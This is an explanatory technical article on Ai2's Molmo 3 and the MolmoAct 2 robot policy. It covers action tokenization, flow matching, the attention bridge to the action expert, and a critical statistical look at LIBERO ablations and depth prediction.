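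On 3 December 2026, Ai2 released a newer model, Molmo 3, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026), the new family combines 3D understanding and spatial reasoning with Molmo 2's general skills. The main model thus includes spatial skills that required a separate specialised version of Molmo 2.

Molmo 3 can also estimate how far away a point is and which way a surface faces, find the same point in several views, and draw a three-dimensional box around an object. It can mark where to hold something and which way to move it. It outputs points as special tokens, whereas many VLMs write coordinates as text.

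Ai2 built 11 new datasets to teach the vision model to judge space. 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how Ai2 checked distance and surface labels point by point by comparing estimates from different methods and camera views. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter version, using only labels that passed the check raised the score for judging surface direction by 7.1 points, to 73.7.

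Another dataset, DoPoints, shows where to hold or push an object and in which direction. A model wrote the steps, and 552 people marked about 141,000 points. Training on the human labels gave a score of 74.0 for the direction of movement, compared with 50.5 for training on labels from a model. This is a reason for some caution about MolmoAct 2's robot data, where a VLM rewrote most of the instructions, although writing a sentence is a different task from marking a direction.

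The next table compares the larger Molmo 3 with two leading closed models. The scores come from Ai2, as reported in *Ai2、3D理解・グラウンディング特化のオープンVLM「Molmo 3」を公開* (2026), an article on Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows open models.

| Task | Molmo 3 8B | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 83.0 | – | 62.0 |
| Distance between two points | 76.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
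| Finding a point in several views (2D MVP-Eval) | 83.0 | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| Matching points between views (CrossPoint) | 90.1 | – | 92.2 |
| Pointing | 86.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| Outlining objects | 68.7 | – | 69.5 |

For the two distance tasks, the score is the share of estimates that fall within a factor of 1.25 of the reference value. For an object two metres away, any estimate from 1.6 to 2.5 metres counts as correct. Molmo 3 is far ahead on both tasks, and the 4-billion-parameter version scores slightly higher, with 83.6 and 77.3. Gemini 4 Argon is slightly ahead on pointing, outlining objects and CrossPoint.

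Ai2 reports that the larger Molmo 3 beats GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 13 abilities, but Ai2 created 11 of the benchmarks, including those for distance. As with Molmo 2-ER, some of the advantage may come from training on the kinds of questions in the tests. But Molmo 3 also beat the best closed models at estimating a camera's field of view on two sets of images, MegaDepth and Stanford2D3D.

The smaller version of Molmo 3 averages 64.5 on seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, and Molmo 2-ER averages 63.8 on a different set of tests, so these averages don't show how much Molmo 3 improves on Molmo 2-ER.

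Local Model Watch reports that Ai2 has tried Molmo 3 as the basis of a robot policy, but gives no success rates. Molmo 3 itself cannot predict robot actions, and Ai2's *Molmo3* collection contained only two vision-language models at launch. MolmoAct 2 still uses Molmo 2-ER. Replacing it would mean repeating the robot training, because the action expert learned to work with Molmo 2-ER's internal state.

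## How does it turn images and an instruction into motion?

MolmoAct 2 has four parts. Three of them make up Molmo 2-ER: an image encoder with 380 million parameters, a small connector and a language model with 4 billion parameters. The fourth part, the action expert, has 621 million parameters and produces the motion.

Ai2 trained the parts in two stages before making a version for each robot. It first trained the VLM to predict motion as tokens, then attached the action expert and trained it to produce motion as ordinary numbers. Suppose a pair of YAM arms has to put a red mug on a tray. The model starts from a prompt to generate the first second of that movement.

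### The prompt

The YAM version takes three pictures as input, always in the order top, left, right. The software resizes each picture to 384 × 384 pixels, and the image encoder divides it into about 730 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The connector merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token, so each picture becomes slightly fewer than 200 tokens. If the top camera's picture covers a table one metre wide, each token represents an area about 7 cm across. Molmo 2 can cut a large picture into several high-resolution crops, but Ai2 dropped this for robot control because cropping pictures from several cameras would have made the input too long.

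After the pictures comes a short text with four pieces of information:

- **Task:** put the red mug on the tray.
- **Setup:** a phrase that names the robot, here a pair of YAM arms.
- **State:** the current positions of the joints and grippers.
- **Control mode:** what the output numbers mean, here "absolute joint pose".

The text ends with a question about which action the robot should take. A marker after the question selects the type of output, because the MolmoAct 2-Think variant can also produce a depth map.

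Each of the two arms has six joints and a gripper, so the state consists of 14 numbers. The user atharva-pantheon lists the same 14 in *MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM-stackcube* for a version retrained to stack cubes. To turn the numbers into tokens, the software first rescales each one to a range from −1 to 1, using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. If those percentiles are −60° and 60° for a shoulder joint, a reading of 24° becomes 0.4. The software then divides the range into 256 equal levels, numbered 0 to 255, and 0.4 falls in level 179. Each level covers a little under half a degree of this joint, so the model receives the joint's starting position only to that precision. The motion it outputs isn't restricted to such levels.

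The model uses the setup and control mode to interpret numbers from different robots. For the YAM and SO-100/101 arms, an action is a set of target joint angles. In BC-Z and BridgeData V2, it is a shift of the gripper. Ai2 kept each dataset's own convention instead of converting all the data to one, and relied on the model to learn which convention goes with which prompt. Fang and colleagues give conflicting information about DROID. In one passage, they say its prompt specifies gripper shifts, but their training recipe and the tokenizer's data table list joint angles.

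### Stage one: predicting motion as tokens

In stage one, Ai2 added 2,048 tokens for actions and 256 for states to the language model's vocabulary. It then trained the whole VLM for 200,000 steps on the mixture of robot recordings, images and text. For a robot example, the correct output is a string of action tokens that encodes the operator's next second of movement. For a picture with a caption, it is the caption. Both kinds of example use the same loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

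L(LM) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | images, prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Here yᵢ is the i-th correct token. That token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

Ai2 also altered the training pictures at random, cropping each one to 95% of its width and height, rotating it by up to 5°, changing its brightness and colours, and blurring one in five. Changes like these make a network less dependent on one exact camera angle or kind of light.

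Ai2 attached the action expert after stage one, so the expert could start from a VLM that already related pictures to robot movements. Fang and colleagues argue that if it had been attached from the start, the model would have had to learn the new tokens, connect them with what it already knew, and fit a motion generator all at once.

### How a second of motion becomes tokens

The first MolmoAct used one token for each number in an action. At 30 commands a second and 14 numbers per command, two YAM arms would need 420 tokens for one second of movement. Because an arm barely moves in a thirtieth of a second, a network could predict most of these tokens correctly by repeating the previous command, and would learn little about the task.

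MolmoAct 2 compresses the motion first. It uses a method called FAST, which Physical Intelligence's *FAST* describes as turning any sequence of robot actions into a dense string of tokens. In Ai2's version, the steps are:

1. **Cut.** Take one second of recorded commands. For YAM, this is a table with 30 rows and 14 columns.
2. **Pad.** Add zeros until every row has 32 numbers. The left arm's joints and gripper come first, then the right arm's, then 18 zeros. A single arm has more zeros, so all robots fit the same format.
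3. **Rescale.** Use the 1st and 99th percentiles to bring each joint's values to roughly −1 to 1. Grippers get separate treatment because many of them are only open or closed.
4. **Transform.** Describe each column as a sum of waves, from very slow to very fast.
5. **Round.** Replace the size of each wave with a whole number.
6. **Merge.** Give common combinations of these whole numbers their own tokens, up to a vocabulary of 2,048.

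Step 4 uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress photographs. For a column of N values x₀ to xₙ₋₁ (with n = N), the size of wave k is

cₖ = sₖ × Σ xⱼ cos(π(j + ½)k / N),

where the sum runs over all N values, s₀ = √(1/N) and every other sₖ = √(2/N). The first wave is flat and captures the average position. The next makes half a swing over the whole second, and later ones swing faster.

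To see why this helps, suppose a column records a joint moving steadily through 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The four waves then have sizes 0.60, −0.45, 0 and −0.03. Almost all the movement is in the first two, because a steady motion contains hardly any fast swings. If the software multiplies the sizes by ten and rounds them, they become 6, −4, 0 and 0. Reversing the transform gives 0.04, 0.19, 0.41 and 0.56. Each position is slightly off, but the motion is close to the original. A larger multiplier would reduce the error but leave fewer zeros.

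Step 6, byte-pair encoding, is effective because of the zeros. Language models use the same method to build a vocabulary from pieces of words. The method starts with one token for each whole number, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, and gives that pair its own token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A long run of zeros can become a single token, so a smooth movement takes far fewer tokens than a jerky one of the same length.

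The process also runs in reverse, but the tokens don't contain the dimensions of the original table. Physical Intelligence notes that the decoder needs the number of time steps and the number of values per step to restore it.

### Why Ai2 rebuilt the tokenizer

Physical Intelligence had already published a general version of its FAST tokenizer, trained on a million real action sequences, along with code for training new ones. The company reports that the general version works well across many robots and that training a custom one usually takes seconds to minutes. Ai2 called FAST one of the field's most useful recent contributions, but objected that nobody outside the company could see the data used to train it.

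A tokenizer's training data determine which movements get short codes. If those data aren't public, someone with an unusual robot can't tell whether the tokenizer was trained on anything like it, and researchers can't repeat the whole training process. Ai2 therefore trained the same kind of tokenizer on data that it could release. YAM, the SO-100/101 and the DROID Franka arm each supplied 30% of the sequences. The remaining 10% came from BC-Z, BridgeData V2 and RT-1, which record actions as shifts of the gripper.

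Fang and colleagues write in their abstract that they used millions of trajectories, but their detailed description gives one million one-second sequences, or about 278 hours of motion. The new tokenizer's main advantage over the original is that others can inspect and rebuild it. They don't claim it is more accurate.

### Stage two: from noise to motion

Rounding an arm's movements into tokens introduces small errors, and the large language model has to produce the tokens one after another, which takes time. In stage two, Ai2 added the action expert, which generates all 30 steps together as ordinary decimal numbers.

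The expert uses flow matching. It begins with random noise, meaning a table of 30 × 32 random numbers, and gradually turns that into a plausible second of motion. During training, it sees mixtures of noise and real motion. If ε is the noise and a is the recorded motion, the mixture is

xₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta.

The variable t measures progress from noise to motion and has nothing to do with time on the clock. At t = 0 the table is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded motion. The mixture moves in a straight line between them, with the velocity

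u = a − ε.

The expert receives the mixture, the value of t and the information from the VLM, written c. It has to predict the velocity without seeing a or ε separately. Its loss is the average squared error:

L(flow) = average of ‖m × (f(xₜ, t, c) − u)‖².

Here f is the expert's prediction. The mask m is 1 for actual values and 0 for padding, so the 18 unused columns don't affect the loss.

Suppose the noise for a single number is −1 and the correct value is 0.5, which would be a shoulder angle of 30° in the example above. At t = 0.4, the mixture is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.4, and the velocity is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. The expert should therefore output 1.5 when it receives −0.4.

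When the robot is working, there is no recorded motion to aim at. The software starts with noise, asks the expert for a velocity, takes a small step in that direction and asks again:

z(new) = z(old) + 0.1 × f(z(old), t, c).

The released models take ten steps. If the expert predicts 1.5 every time, each step adds 0.15, so the value goes from −1 to −0.85, then −0.70, and reaches 0.5 after the tenth.

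### Why start from noise?

Having the expert predict the motion directly can fail, because there is often more than one good way to move. Suppose half of the operators steered the arm around a bottle on the left, labelled −1, and half on the right, labelled 1. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, 0, and drive the arm into the bottle.

Flow matching handles this better because different noise can lead to different motions. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, as in MolmoAct 2, then halfway through, a value of 0.4 has an 83% chance of belonging to a line that ends at 1. The best prediction of the velocity there is 0.53, which pushes the value further towards 1. At −0.4, the best prediction is −0.53. The values separate into two groups, so the arm goes around one side or the other.

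In such cases the path from noise to motion curves, and ten straight steps only approximate it. The result also depends on the random starting numbers, so the same pictures and instruction can produce a slightly different movement each time. For repeatable tests, Hugging Face's *MolmoAct2 Policy* recommends a setting that fixes the random numbers for each attempt.

Ai2 also got more practice out of each recording by pairing it with several random tables and values of t. Each pair puts the expert at a different point on a different line, but all the lines end at the same recorded motion. The VLM processes the pictures only once for the whole set, so the additional practice takes fairly little computing. Ai2 used four pairs in stage two because memory was limited, and eight when it later trained a version for each robot.

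### Inside the action expert

The expert is a transformer, the same type of network as the language model, with 36 layers. It represents each of the 30 time steps as a list of 768 numbers. It can compare any step with any other, whereas a language model can only use earlier text. If the gripper has to close at step 20, the expert can take this into account when it computes the approach at step 10.

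Each layer lets the time steps exchange information, brings in information from the VLM, and then processes each time step separately. The value of t adjusts all three operations, because almost pure noise needs different treatment from a nearly finished motion. At the start of training, Ai2 set the last part of the network to output velocities close to zero, so the new expert wouldn't begin with large random movements.

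The files of a released model may contain fewer than 621 million parameters for the expert. For example, atharva-pantheon lists about 578 million. According to *MolmoAct2, in depth* (2026), a blog post by an outside developer, the files leave out 43 million parameters, nearly all of them inactive, and the loading software adds them back.

### How the expert reads the vision-language model

The expert gets all its information about the mug and the tray from the VLM, through a mechanism called attention. It does not receive the pictures or the instruction directly.

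An attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query describes what kind of information would be useful at one position. Each key describes what another position contains, and the matching value holds the content. The layer scores every key against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the values. If a query scores 3 against the key for the mug, 1 against the tray and 0 against the wall, the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the result is mostly information about the mug.

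In the VLM, queries, keys and values all come from the prompt. In the expert, the queries come from the 30 steps of the unfinished motion, but the keys and values come from the VLM:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query, here 96. Dividing the scores by the square root of d keeps them from growing as d increases. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights.

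The VLM also has 36 layers, each with its own keys and values for every token in the prompt. Each layer of the expert reads from the corresponding layer of the VLM, an arrangement Fang and colleagues call per-layer key-value conditioning. For each token, a VLM layer produces a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each. A trained adapter converts each of these to the 768 numbers that the expert uses.

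Per-layer conditioning lets the expert use intermediate results that aren't needed for the VLM's final output. A simpler design would pass on only the hidden states from the VLM's final layer, so that one output would have to contain everything the expert needs after 35 earlier layers of processing.

Fang and colleagues contrast their design with robot models that rely on the final hidden states. In π0, however, the part that generates motion also shares attention with the VLM at every layer, though the connection differs in detail from MolmoAct 2's.

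The design also lets the large VLM run once and store its keys and values, because these depend on the pictures and the prompt, which stay the same while the expert turns noise into motion. Only the much smaller expert has to run ten times. This is why Ai2 calls the connection a "KV-cache bridge" in its announcement.

### Keeping the expert from changing the VLM

In stage two, the VLM continued to practise predicting action tokens and text while the expert learned flow matching. Ai2 simply added the two losses:

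L = L(LM) + L(flow).

Training would normally adjust every parameter that affects the total loss. It works backwards from the error through the network and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. Because the expert reads the VLM's keys and values, training on the expert's errors would also change the VLM.

Ai2 blocked this path with a technique called knowledge insulation. The expert could still read the keys and values, but the backward calculation stopped there, so the flow loss changed only the expert and its adapters. The VLM learned only from tokens.

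The block protects the VLM while the expert is still new. The expert starts stage two untrained, and its early errors come mostly from that. Adjusting the VLM to reduce those errors could damage what it has learned about pictures, language and space. The disadvantage is that the VLM can't adapt to the expert, which has to work with the keys and values the VLM already produces.

Ai2 removed the insulation when it trained the version for each robot, because by then it made no consistent difference. On LIBERO, the final recipe scored 97.20% without insulation and 97.05% with it, a gap of three trials in 2,000. Fang and colleagues report no such comparison for stage two, where the expert is untrained and insulation should matter most, and they based their choice there on earlier research.

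### Hiding the correct tokens

Training on both kinds of output at once could leak the answer to the expert. To learn to predict action tokens, the VLM processes the prompt followed by the correct action tokens, so it computes keys and values for those tokens too. These encode the motion that the expert is supposed to generate. If the expert could read them, it would learn to decode them instead of using the pictures. It would do very well in training but fail on a real robot, where the correct action tokens aren't available.

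Ai2 therefore hid the action tokens from the expert, which can read only the pictures, task, setup, state and control mode. This prevents the leak because a language model processes text in order, so the earlier part of the prompt cannot contain information about the tokens that follow.

### Back to joint angles

After ten steps, the expert has produced a table of 30 rows and 32 columns. The software keeps the 14 columns that the YAM arms use and reverses the rescaling, so the 0.5 for the shoulder joint in the example becomes 30°. It then sends the rows to the arms one at a time over the next second.

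The conversion works only with the right percentiles. If the software used −90° and 90° for the same joint, 0.5 would become 45°. Ai2 therefore includes a file of these statistics with its models. Hugging Face, which added MolmoAct 2 to its robotics software, warns users not to replace the LIBERO statistics with the approximate ones that come with its copy of the dataset.

The finished model can still produce motion as tokens, because the VLM was trained to do so throughout. *MolmoAct2-LIBERO*, the description of one released version, recommends the continuous output and reserves the tokens for comparison and debugging.

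### How much do these choices matter?

Fang and colleagues tested two parts of the design by changing one at a time, a method called ablation. For each version, they attached a new expert to the stage-one VLM, skipped stage two, and trained on the LIBERO demonstrations with otherwise identical settings.

The MolmoAct 2 paper compares the standard per-layer design for passing information from the VLM to the expert with two alternatives. One uses the VLM's final hidden states, and the other keeps attention heads separate. Heads are the smaller comparisons that an attention layer runs in parallel. The VLM has eight sets of keys and values for its heads. The standard design joins all eight before the adapter converts them, so information from different heads can mix. The per-head variant sends each set to one matching head in the expert.

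In the other test, they varied the number of flow samples, meaning the pairs of noise and t for each recording.

| What the expert reads | Flow samples | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden states | 8 | 97.0 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Every layer, heads separate | 8 | 95.8 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Every layer, heads joined | 8 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 89.8 | 95.9 |
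| Every layer, heads joined | 4 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 95.15 |
| Every layer, heads joined | 2 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 95.05 |
| Every layer, heads joined | 1 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 87.6 | 94.15 |

The chosen design has the highest average in both tests. If each average covers 2,000 trials, as in Ai2's main LIBERO results, reading every layer instead of only the final one reduced failures from 120 to 82. This 1.9-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.3. Using eight flow samples instead of one raised the average by 1.75 points, with an interval of about 0.4 to 3.1. Chance variation between trials is unlikely to fully explain either gain.

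The smaller differences are much less certain. Joining the heads gained 1.1 points over keeping them separate, but the interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.4. Using four flow samples instead of two added only two successes in 2,000 trials. Results for a single suite vary even more. On Long, two samples scored higher than eight, and on Spatial, the final hidden states scored higher than both per-layer designs.

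As in the comparison of Molmo 2 with Molmo 2-ER, these intervals leave out variation between training runs, because Fang and colleagues list only one result for each version. The winning rows in their two tables are identical in every column, which suggests they come from the same training run. If that run did well by chance, both design choices would look better than they are.

Hugging Face's results suggest that LIBERO scores can easily move by a point without a change in design. It trained Ai2's finished LIBERO model for another 10,000 steps, keeping the design the same, and measured 98.25% instead of Ai2's 97.20%. On Long, the score rose from 93.2% to 96.6%. Hugging Face also waited 50 simulation steps before starting the robot, because objects in the simulator hadn't always settled after the usual ten, which could lower the measured success rate. Some of the improvement may come from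 the longer wait rather than the additional training. The gain of about one point is as large as the gap between the two per-layer designs, and more than half of the gap between per-layer conditioning and hidden states.

In the same tables, the best version that skipped stage two averaged 95.9% on LIBERO, and the finished model, which included it, averaged 97.2%. If the settings were otherwise the same, stage two added about 1.3 points, mostly on Long and Spatial. It may help more on real robots, since it trains the expert on 30-step motions from several kinds of arm before any of them gets its own version.

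All of these comparisons took place in simulation, on tasks the models had trained on. Scores were already around 95%, so a better design had little room to score much higher. Ai2 did not test an expert that reads only hidden states, or one trained with a single flow sample, on a real robot. Its tests on physical arms compare complete models that also differ in training data and vision models, so they can't show how much of MolmoAct 2's performance comes from the way it connects vision to motion.

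## Does predicting depth before acting help?

MolmoAct 2-Think predicts a coarse depth map before it moves the arm. On LIBERO it succeeded slightly more often than the base model, but each call took more than four times as long.

Fang and colleagues built the variant because imitation learning never requires a network to output a distance. The right command depends on how far away the mug is, what it blocks from view and how much free space surrounds it, but a network can often copy the operator fairly well without estimating any of this. For example, it might learn to close the gripper when the mug reaches a certain place in the image, which fails if someone moves the camera.

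Predicting depth trains the model explicitly to estimate distance. MolmoAct 2-Think keeps the depth prediction step from the first MolmoAct but drops the step that predicted the gripper's path.

### A grid of 100 codes

To create the training targets, Ai2 again ran Depth Anything V2 on the robot recordings. A second network then compressed each depth map in three steps:

1. Resize the map to 320 × 320 pixels.
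2. Reduce it to a grid of 10 × 10 cells, one for each block of 32 × 32 pixels.
3. Replace the description of each cell with the closest match from a list of 128 standard ones, called a codebook.

This leaves 100 codes, each a whole number from 0 to 127. The codes are labels for patterns of depth, so code 80 doesn't mean twice as far away as code 40. A whole map takes up less than 90 bytes. The language model predicts the codes as tokens, and the action expert reads them along with the rest of the prompt.

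The depth targets are estimates from another network, Depth Anything V2, so if it misjudges a glass or a shiny tray, MolmoAct 2-Think learns the same mistake. Ai2's YAM setup has Intel RealSense cameras that can measure depth, but the targets for YAM are estimates too. MolmoAct 2-Think also reuses the codebook from the first MolmoAct, which Lee and colleagues trained on 10 million depth maps from RT-1, BridgeData V2 and BC-Z. None of those datasets show any of the three robots that MolmoAct 2 mainly uses.

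The grid covers only one camera, normally the first in the list. With a pair of YAM arms, that is the overhead camera. The two close-up cameras provide ordinary pictures but no depth map, although they have the best view of a grasp.

### Updating only the cells that change

Predicting 100 codes one after another is slow, but much of the scene stays the same from one moment to the next. MolmoAct 2-Think therefore stores its latest grid and replaces only the cells where the picture has changed.

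The software divides the new and previous pictures into the same 10 × 10 grid. Each patch has 1,024 pixels with three colour values, or 3,072 numbers in total. It compares the old patch x with the new patch y by their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²).

Identical patches have a similarity of 1. If the similarity falls below 0.996, the model predicts a new code for that cell, and otherwise it keeps the old one. At the start of a task the model has no stored grid, so it predicts all 100 codes.

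Suppose an arm moves a mug and changes 20 of the 100 cells, in a block five rows high and four columns wide in the middle of the picture. The model goes through the grid row by row. It copies the cells before the block, predicts four new codes, copies the cells up to the block's next row, and so on to the end. Each new code needs its own pass through the language model, but a run of copied cells needs only one. That makes 20 passes for the new codes and six for the copied runs, or about 26 instead of 100. If the 20 cells were scattered across the grid, the total could reach 41.

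The threshold is strict enough that nine black pixels out of 1,024 in a plain white patch trigger a new prediction. But cosine similarity ignores a change that multiplies every pixel value by the same factor. This is useful when somebody dims the lights, because the model doesn't have to redo the whole grid. It could also hide a real change. If a plain grey box slides over a white table and fills a whole patch, the patch's red, green and blue values all fall in proportion and the similarity stays at 1. The edges of the box would still trigger updates, so the stale codes would mostly be in the middle of large, plain objects.

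Slow movements could cause a similar error. The software compares each picture only with the one before, so small changes can add up without any of them crossing the threshold. Fang and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurs.

### Training with imperfect depth

MolmoAct 2-Think starts from the same stage-one model as the base version. In stage two, a third of its robot examples train it to predict an action, a third a depth map and a third both. For the LIBERO version, Ai2 dropped the depth-only examples and used equal shares of the other two types. It also added two safeguards against bad depth predictions.

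The first safeguard is to add noise to the depth codes during training. The model normally receives the correct code for every earlier cell when it is trained to predict the next one. On a robot it has only its own predictions, and a mistake in one cell can affect the later cells and the action. Ai2 therefore replaced 10% of the input depth codes with random ones and left the target codes unchanged. This makes about ten cells wrong in every grid, which should keep the model from relying too heavily on any one cell.

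The second is a gate that controls how strongly the depth codes influence the action expert. Each of the expert's 36 layers has its own gate, a number between 0 and 1:

g = σ(w · c + b).

Here c is an average of the information in the rest of the prompt, including the pictures and the instruction, and w and b are learned. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The software multiplies the keys and values of the depth tokens by g before the expert uses them. Ai2 initialized b to −4, which makes the gate g about 0.018, so the expert starts with almost no depth information. Training can then increase g in the layers where depth reduces the error.

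### The gain on LIBERO

MolmoAct 2-Think averaged 98.1% on LIBERO, compared with 97.2% for the base model. The table also lists three other versions without depth and the two simpler depth recipes that Fang and colleagues tested.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 97.8 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 97.20 |
| Base, with knowledge insulation | 96.8 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 97.05 |
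| Base, without practice on action tokens | 95.8 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 96.95 |
| Base, after Hugging Face's extra training | 98.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 98.25 |
| Think, depth in every example | 97.6 | 99.6 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.50 |
| Think, half the examples without depth | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 97.65 |
| Think, same mix plus noise and gate | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.10 |

Over 2,000 trials each, the base model failed 56 times and MolmoAct 2-Think 38 times. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

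√(0.981 × 0.019 / 2000 + 0.972 × 0.028 / 2000) ≈ 0.0048,

or 0.48 percentage points. The gap of 0.9 points is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from just below zero to 1.8 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time.

Fang and colleagues say the gain is real rather than noise, partly because it is largest on Long, the hardest suite. MolmoAct 2-Think failed 11 fewer of the 500 trials on Long than the base model did, a difference of only about 1.5 standard errors. The base model's score on Long also looks low compared with two other versions without depth, which were trained with slightly different settings and scored 95.0% and 94.8%. MolmoAct 2-Think succeeded in only two and three more trials than those versions, respectively.

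More training may help as much as predicting depth does. After extra training, Hugging Face's version of the base model scored slightly above MolmoAct 2-Think, though under somewhat different test conditions.

The ablations suggest that depth alone adds little. With depth in every training example and neither safeguard, the model failed 50 times, six fewer than the base model. Mixing in examples without depth reduced the failures to 47, and adding the noise and the gate reduced them to 38. That last reduction is the largest, but it is only about one standard error. It came entirely from Goal, where the model failed nine fewer times. The other three scores stayed exactly the same, an unusual coincidence for two separately trained models. Fang and colleagues always switched the noise and the gate on together, so the results can't separate their effects.

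LIBERO is also a poor test of whether predicting depth helps, because its tasks are familiar and its cameras are fixed. Knowing the distance to an object should matter more in an unfamiliar scene. The technical report promises the same comparison on MolmoSpaces and MolmoBot, two simulated benchmarks that test models on new scenes, but gives results only for LIBERO. A robustness test on real YAM arms includes MolmoAct 2-Think but not the base model, so it can't isolate the effect of depth either.

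### Is it worth the extra time?

On LIBERO, with one H100 processor, a call takes about 790 milliseconds with MolmoAct 2-Think and 180 with the base model. Predicting depth presumably accounts for most of the 610-millisecond difference.

Ai2 reports that updating only the changed cells gives a 17% speedup over predicting the full grid. A full prediction would take about 920 to 950 milliseconds per call, depending on how Ai2 calculated the percentage. The shortcut saves roughly 130 to 160 milliseconds, or about a fifth of the time spent on depth.

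That is much less than the example with 20 changed cells would suggest. One possible reason is that far more than 20 cells change between calls on LIBERO, because the software compares pictures taken before and after the arm has moved for a full second of simulated time. Another possible reason is that the pattern of changed cells differs every time. A processor can run a fixed sequence of calculations efficiently by recording it once and replaying it, but this works less well when the sequence keeps changing. Ai2 doesn't report how many cells typically change, a figure that would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

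Ai2's announcement also describes the mechanism as predicting depth only when this is likely to improve performance. But the rule in the technical report responds to changes in the picture, whether or not depth would help with the task. The gate does depend on the situation, but it acts after the model has produced the codes, so closing it saves no time.

The LIBERO score doesn't reflect delays, because the simulator pauses until the next commands arrive. A real mug can roll away while the robot waits. The base model could process four new pictures in the time MolmoAct 2-Think needs for one. A fairer comparison would let the base model use that time to look again and correct its movement more often. It might gain as much from this as from predicting depth, but Fang and colleagues didn't test it.

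For most robots, predicting depth before acting isn't an option without further training. Ai2's description of the general version, *MolmoAct2-Think*, presents it as a starting point for training and doesn't include code for running it. Ai2's ready-to-run version is for LIBERO, and Hugging Face's robotics software supports only the base model.

Outside that benchmark, hqfang's *YAMBox2 groceries* describes a version for putting groceries into a container with two YAM arms. The only reported test compared its predicted commands with those in one recording from the dataset used to train it, and the mean squared error was 0.0012. As hqfang points out, this doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task. It also doesn't show whether depth helps, since there is no matching result for a model without it.

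### Does the depth map explain the action?

Software can turn the 100 codes back into a rough depth map, so a person can check what the model predicted. Ai2's *MolmoAct2-Think-LIBERO* recommends using the map to monitor actions before a robot carries them out, along with other safety checks. If the map shows a flat table where there is a tall box, the operator has good reason to stop the arm.

A reassuring depth map is weaker evidence because it doesn't show where the gripper will go next, unlike the path that the first MolmoAct predicted. In the example above, 80 of the map's 100 cells would also be copied from earlier moments.

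The larger problem is that an accurate map doesn't show that the model used it. The action expert also gets information about the original pictures from the VLM, so it can generate a movement without relying on the depth codes. The gate can block most of the depth information, and half of the LIBERO training examples contain no depth at all. Ai2 designed these features to keep the arm working when the depth prediction is wrong, but the better they work, the less a person can infer about the action from the map.

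If predicting depth improves the action, the reason may be something other than the distances. The language model can draw on all the pictures and the instruction as it produces each depth token, so the keys and values for that token may carry useful information that doesn't appear in the map. The extra 100 tokens also give the model more computation before it acts. Researchers could test this by training a version that produces 100 meaningless tokens and seeing whether it improves as much.

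Two simpler experiments need no new training:

- **Turn depth off.** The same trained model could attempt the tasks with and without its depth step. hqfang's instructions explain how to do this with a single setting. If the success rate stayed the same, any advantage over the base model would have to come from training on depth rather than from predicting it during the task.
- **Change the map.** Researchers could replace the predicted codes with codes from another scene, or move one object closer in the map, and leave the pictures unchanged. If the arm then reached for the wrong place, the depth codes would clearly be influencing it.

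Fang and colleagues don't report either experiment or how far the gates opened during training. They write that MolmoAct 2-Think's interpretability helps with diagnosis, but the results they cite for this are success rates.

The 2025 research on the first MolmoAct leaves the same question open. Lee and colleagues set out six questions for their experiments, and none was whether the model's depth map or path caused its actions. In one test, ten people wrote 87 instructions for 30 pictures from the internet, and several models drew a path for each. Voters preferred MolmoAct's paths to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and a specialised model. No robot had to follow the paths, so the test shows only that people found them sensible.

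A model can get good results without a visible reasoning step. On LIBERO, π0, which generates motions directly, scored 94.2%. CoT-VLA, which generates a picture of an intermediate goal before acting, scored 83.9%, and ThinkAct, which also plans before acting, scored 84.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the scores don't show that reasoning made CoT-VLA and ThinkAct worse.

### Can a user steer it with a drawn path?

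Ai2 says in its announcement that MolmoAct 2 can use "visual traces" that show the path a user wants the robot to take. The first MolmoAct had this feature and did well in a test of it. MolmoAct 2's technical report describes no such input and no test of steering. The model's prompts can call for an action, a depth map or both, but none mentions a path.

The instructions for running the models don't include a path either. In Ai2's example for MolmoAct 2-Think, the user supplies camera pictures, a task, the robot's state and the stored depth grid. Hugging Face describes the base model's main settings in detail, and none is for a path.

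A user can draw a line on the camera picture before giving it to MolmoAct 2. The first MolmoAct could follow such a line because 40% of the examples in its first stage of training had the gripper's future path drawn on the picture, and the model learned to produce the matching action. Fang and colleagues describe no such examples for MolmoAct 2. Without them, the model might treat the line as a mark on the table or ignore it.

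Even the first MolmoAct skipped its own reasoning, the depth and path predictions, when a user drew a path for it to follow. It went directly from the marked picture to an action. The steering test therefore showed that the model could follow a user's path, but not that it normally followed the path it predicted.

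## How fast is it, and can it react while moving?

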